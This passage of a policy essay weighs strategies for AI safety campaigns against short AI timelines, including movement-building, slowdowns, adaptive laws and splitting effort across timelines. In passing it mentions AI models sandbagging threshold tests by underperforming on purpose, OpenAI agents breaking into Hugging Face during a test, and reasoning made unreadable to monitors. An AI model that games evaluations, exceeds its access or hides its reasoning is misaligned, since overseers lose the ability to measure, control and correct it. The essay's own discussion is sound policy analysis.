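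Partial wins also matter. If a campaign for a first binding rule took a median of two years, in line with most past cases, it would have a 67% chance of beating a four-year deadline and a 33% chance of beating a one-year deadline. But a narrow first rule could arrive in time and still do little to reduce the main danger.

A single deadline is also a simplification. Mowshowitz still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return, but expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course. The formula can describe this too. If a movement's influence halves every $a$ years, $a/(a+m)$ is the average share of today's influence that remains when the campaign wins. With a halving time of four years, that share is 44% for the five-year campaign and 14% for the 25-year campaign.

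## Strategies proposed for a short timetable

A campaign that takes about five years has a fair chance of finishing before a deadline in the 2030s but a poor chance before one in 2027. Given these odds, some AI safety advocates want to build a mass movement as fast as possible. Others think a movement would do more harm than good, and would rather work on slowing AI down or having good laws ready.

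### The case against a mass movement

Besides worrying about outdated compute thresholds, Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that people judge a movement by whether it wins its specific demands, so leaders who change a demand can look like traitors and split their own side. In his example, road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see whether the risk of losing control of AI is falling.

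The incident reports that California and the European Commission have asked for may eventually fill some of that gap. But the companies supply the reports, so a low count could mean that they missed some incidents.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. A movement large enough to matter would include people who care mainly about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and their demands are easier to explain and win. He thinks the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If safety groups had visibly organised it, supporters of the ban could have called it manufactured. He prefers narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has supported laws against child sexual abuse material.

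The 2026 votes against data centres support his view on takeover. Few opponents told pollsters that they distrusted AI itself, and the rules they won cover land, water and electricity. The nuclear freeze also shows how politicians can adopt a popular demand and weaken it.

Anti-smoking campaigners, however, kept demanding clean air while the policies based on that demand changed. It first won separate seats on aeroplanes and later justified full bans on smoking indoors. A demand for public oversight of AI could last in the same way, because it does not depend on how developers train their models. Leicht objects that politicians can satisfy a vague demand with a weak policy. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, promised auditors but gave nobody the power to enforce the promise. A demand can still be specific about legal powers without being specific about technology. Campaigners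 could have asked in 2023 for inspectors with legal power to stop a release. That demand would still be current, and the accord would not have met it.

Leicht also fears that the public will blame moderate groups for what extreme ones do. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack. The article notes that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable violence against oil executives, and suggests that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence.

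Disruptive protest can help moderates. An earlier Transformer article describes Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits it with raising the issue's profile, and more moderate groups then made progress. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public can tell the two kinds of group apart. He doubts that it could happen in AI safety, where the same donors are likely to fund both.

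### The case for building one quickly

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that companies and governments already know of useful safety measures but don't apply them. One such measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. The American government's AI Action Plan mentions screening, but the government had not made it compulsory by mid-2026.

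The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. By his count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people, and about three were willing to make some sacrifice to push for safety. He says the number discussing it doubles roughly every five and a half months. But growth from "a handful" in early 2023 to 40 by mid-2026 is closer to one doubling a year. Half of Congress would be discussing the subject by late 2027 at the faster rate, and by about spring 2029 at the slower one. The author tells readers to discount his case somewhat because his own organisation does this kind of advocacy.

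He mostly proposes insider advocacy, repeated until it works. PauseAI thinks insiders also need public support. It says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its concerns but asked for more public support. Reagan's officials similarly said that public pressure on Congress pushed them into arms talks.

When told there is no time, supporters of movement-building reply that if time is too short for a movement, it is too short for most other things, so people may as well plan for the futures in which there is time. This is a good reply to anyone counting on a new law, since first binding rules have usually taken 18 to 32 months. It is a weaker reply to anyone who favors persuasion inside the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic changed their plans within weeks of the summer's incidents. Someone who expects the deadline in 2027 therefore has a reason to try persuading the companies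 from inside instead.

The freeze campaign is the best evidence that a movement can grow very large in about two years, though it relied on existing churches and unions. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the British abolitionists, who changed public opinion very quickly. Parliament took longer, banning the slave trade in 1807, two decades after the abolitionists formed their committee, and ending slavery itself three decades after that.

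Size alone does not guarantee a movement's success either. The CeSIA essay contrasts the roughly 500 people who work on AI safety governance with the 3,907 non-governmental organisations that the UN climate convention had admitted as observers by 2025. Those organisations have still not won a worldwide restraint on fossil fuels.

A movement may form whatever safety advocates decide. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) predicts that most people who protest about AI or regulate it will care mainly about how AI affects their existing political aims. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the law.

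Leicht agrees that the movement will happen. In a reply to the essay *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, he says he objects only to tying fears of extinction to it. He thinks people with those fears could be strong enough to popularise a crude policy but too weak to improve it. He had predicted that a popular pause would leave out export controls, but a commenter pointed out that the data centre moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders already included them.

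### Slowing AI first

If AI moves too fast for politics, campaigners could ask for a slowdown first and use the extra time to write better rules. Amodei's September essay and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter made this idea respectable within the industry. Leicht opposes a full pause but supports preparing for a slowdown. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three ways to carry one out.

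- **Input limits** reduce the resources, such as computing power, that companies spend on developing AI. They are easy to measure, but he thinks companies could evade them fairly easily.
- **Safety gates** require a developer to meet a standard before continuing.
- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress in a given period.

He would use all three in sequence.

One objection to a slowdown is that it requires the political power it is supposed to buy time to build. 80,000 Hours argues that the American government could easily stop the race if it wanted to, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known locations. But the charity thinks AI risk would first have to become one of the country's top two or three priorities, and voters currently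 rank it far lower.

A strong international agreement that includes a slowdown may greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The CeSIA essay cites a tentative estimate, published by Redwood Research, that the risk is about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does now and about 7% under such an agreement. The person who made the estimate has since narrowed the gap, though according to the essay, an agreement would still lower the risk. The AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of such a slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on the United States and China reaching a deal by 2029. For comparison, the INF Treaty took six years from Reagan's first offer to the signing.

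Smaller slowdowns need less power, so a campaign might begin with one. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei ranks possible agreements between rival governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. But the easy agreements would not slow development much, so they would add little time for anything else.

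A president can also act without Congress, as the brief export controls of June 2026 showed. But Trump has rejected a slowdown, and the next president can undo such an order as easily as Trump undid Biden's.

Leicht argues that a full pause would leave the world in a worse position when development restarted, because investors would leave, companies would put their chips to other uses, and governments or secretive groups might look for another route to advanced AI. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that a pause is meant to be spent improving safety, and asks what people who want only transparency and audits would do if an audit found a system too dangerous to continue. One answer is the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for a limited period. That would pause only a single company, and it would depend on the Secretary's willingness to use the power.

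The seven-month halt that biologists began in 1974 is the strongest precedent for slowing first. It gave them time to hold the Asilomar meeting, and rules followed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The nuclear freeze is a poor precedent because its supporters asked for a halt first and never got one.

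### Preparing for the next window

Advocates who cannot create the political will can still prepare for when it appears. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the policy window after ChatGPT's release had been too small for everything policy groups tried to achieve. He expected a larger window soon when he wrote in November 2026. If nobody has worked out a sensible way to pace AI by then, he warns, politicians will choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning all new models.

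The tobacco and climate movements support the case for preparing early. The tobacco law of 2009, and probably the climate law of 2022, drew on work done for bills that had failed years earlier. The AI Office in Brussels is another example, because it already knew the developers when it gained its powers amid the incidents of 2026.

The response to Hugging Face shows the limits of the strategy, because Congress has not voted on the bills that were ready. Proposals need organisations that can press for them, so the argument about movements applies here too.

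A hurried law can also do lasting damage, as the cigarette label law did when it shielded the companies from sick smokers' claims. In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht says the drafters of the EU's AI Act kept aiming at the AI of the day, but the technology moved on. He admits that he could not have given a strong answer if the American government had asked him for the ideal AI policy.

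This is compatible with the CeSIA essay's claim that good ideas are plentiful. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections are well-developed proposals that would help whatever form AI takes, but there is no complete system for governing much more powerful AI. Leicht also thinks advocates weaken their case by describing AI as the riskiest technology in history and then asking for small measures, because politicians want a solution that matches the problem.

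*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that the government avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This lowers the risk of a badly aimed law, but it assumes that officials will recognise the need in time and have the authority to act. Despite its expertise, the FDA could not regulate tobacco until Congress gave it that authority.

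### Rules that adapt

Another response to fast-moving AI is to pass a law that officials can revise. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the choice between regulating too early and waiting too long, because that choice assumes governments get only one attempt. Laws can change as people learn more, but Congress often takes more than a decade to return to a subject, so the original law has to allow for revision.

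Legislators can keep AI laws from becoming outdated in several ways. They can delegate the details to officials, as the AI Act does with its compute threshold. They can schedule reviews, as the Montreal Protocol does. Or they can attach duties to companies instead of to technical features of a model. SB 53 partly does this by reserving its main duties for the developers with the highest revenue, a test that new training methods do not make obsolete. But revenue doesn't measure danger, and a small or secretive developer could build a risky model without earning much.

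A conditional law would be passed now but take effect only when AI reached a stated ability or had a stated effect. Leicht thinks this works better in theory than in practice. If an expert panel decides when the condition is met, companies cannot plan. If the law relies on a test instead, developers can train their models to score below the threshold or have them deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it later dropped, was a voluntary version of such a rule.

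The ozone treaty is still the best argument for adaptive rules, but its members wanted to tighten it. Officials could also revise the biologists' guidelines, and they relaxed them, reasonably in that case. Officials under pressure from an industry may relax rules for worse reasons. They may also leave rules unchanged, as the Commission had done with its threshold by April 2026. A safer design would keep strict rules in place unless officials decide to relax them. For example, legislators could require a threshold to tighten on a fixed date unless officials publish reasons against it.

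### Ordinary policy for a technology that spreads slowly

Some researchers think this hurry is unnecessary. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", expect it to change society about as fast as electricity and computers did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold over decades and that policy should promote the spread of AI and improve resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

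They defend the safety half of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They expect the labour market to change slowly because new abilities take time to diffuse. Companies have to build products around them, reorganise their work and deal with regulators. On misuse, they separately argue that governments should spread defences across society instead of relying on nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands), because a single point of control can fail. They do not recommend waiting, and they warn that governments that fail to invest heavily in resilience will end up taking extreme measures that cost more and work less well.

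*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, accepts much of what they say about slow adoption and unreliable benchmarks, but says they understate how much AI could change human life. The incidents of 2026 also suggest that slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had to reorganise its work to use them. If AI speeds up AI research inside the companies that build it, slow adoption elsewhere will not delay that either.

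Ordinary policy suits tobacco and climate change because their harms accumulate, so a late rule still prevents many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is harder to defend for harms that happen once and cannot be undone, although defences such as better software security would reduce some of those too.

### Dividing effort between short and long timelines

Since nobody can settle which of these forecasts is right, a movement could divide its work among them. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median forecast for transformative AI was 2038, and that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science, and he regards its arrival as the deadline for making AI safe. If the median deadline were 2038, the five-year campaign would have a 71% chance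 of finishing in time and the 25-year campaign a 32% chance.

In *Broad Timelines*, published by the research group Forethought, Ord (2026) argues that planners should consider the whole range of dates when advanced AI might arrive instead of committing to a short or long timeline. Even people who expect AI soon usually admit a substantial chance that it will take much longer. Short timelines call for immediate protective measures, and longer ones call for other kinds of preparation. Ord adds that considering the whole range matters even more for people's combined efforts than for each person's own work. One person can specialise in work that pays off by 2028 while another trains organisers for the 2030s.

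Leong's warning of 2022, that outreach takes time to bear fruit, gives a reason to favour quick work. The size of the effect depends on the deadline. If the deadline arrives at a constant rate with a median wait of $a$ years, a programme that produces nothing for its first $\ell$ years has a chance of

$$2^{-\ell/a}$$

of reaching the point where it starts to help. For a three-year lag, the chance is 13% with a median deadline of one year, 59% with four years and 88% with 16 years. Recruiting students is a bad bet in the first case and a good one in the last.

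People who expect AI soon often say that work aimed at short timelines matters more in any case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its authors call a rough research note, recommends weighing two things: how likely each timeline is, and how much good a strategy would do if that timeline turned out to be right. The second is what they call leverage. In symbols, the value of a strategy is

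$$V = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of timeline $i$ and $L_i$ is the leverage in it. The note argues that the usual case for short timelines overlooks important considerations on the other side.

Suppose the 25-year and five-year campaigns cost the same, but the 25-year campaign would win something bigger. Its chance of finishing in time is lower by a factor of $(a+25)/(a+5)$, so its gain must be larger by at least that factor for it to be worth choosing.

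| Median deadline | Chance for the 5-year campaign | Chance for the 25-year campaign | How much bigger the slow campaign's prize must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17% | 4% | 4.3 times |
| 24 years | 83% | 49% | 1.7 times |
| Equal chance of either | 50% | 26% | 1.9 times |

The last row is much closer to the second than to the first. More than 90% of the slow campaign's chance of success comes from the future with plenty of time. Even someone who thinks a one-year deadline is 50% likely can therefore reasonably support slow work if its prize is twice as large. Someone who is 95% sure of the short deadline would need a prize about 3.3 times as large.

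The climate bill of 2009–10 and the nuclear freeze both support dividing effort, since the bill failed partly because it lacked the long-term organising that the freeze could draw on. The main argument against dividing effort is that some work achieves little below a certain size. A movement that can bring a few hundred people to a march may achieve nothing with half its budget, and the same may be true of a two-person lobbying office.

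Some work would be useful on either timeline. Current models write out much of their reasoning in readable words, which helps developers notice when something is wrong. Ord thinks that research which made this reasoning unreadable in exchange for a real gain in ability could be among the most harmful ever done, and suggests a norm against it. Ord points out that societies already have strong norms against things they are able to do. Supporters of the norm would first have to persuade the researchers at a few companies, a group not much larger than the biologists of 1974. Unlike the biologists, those companies would permanently give up an advantage over their competitors.
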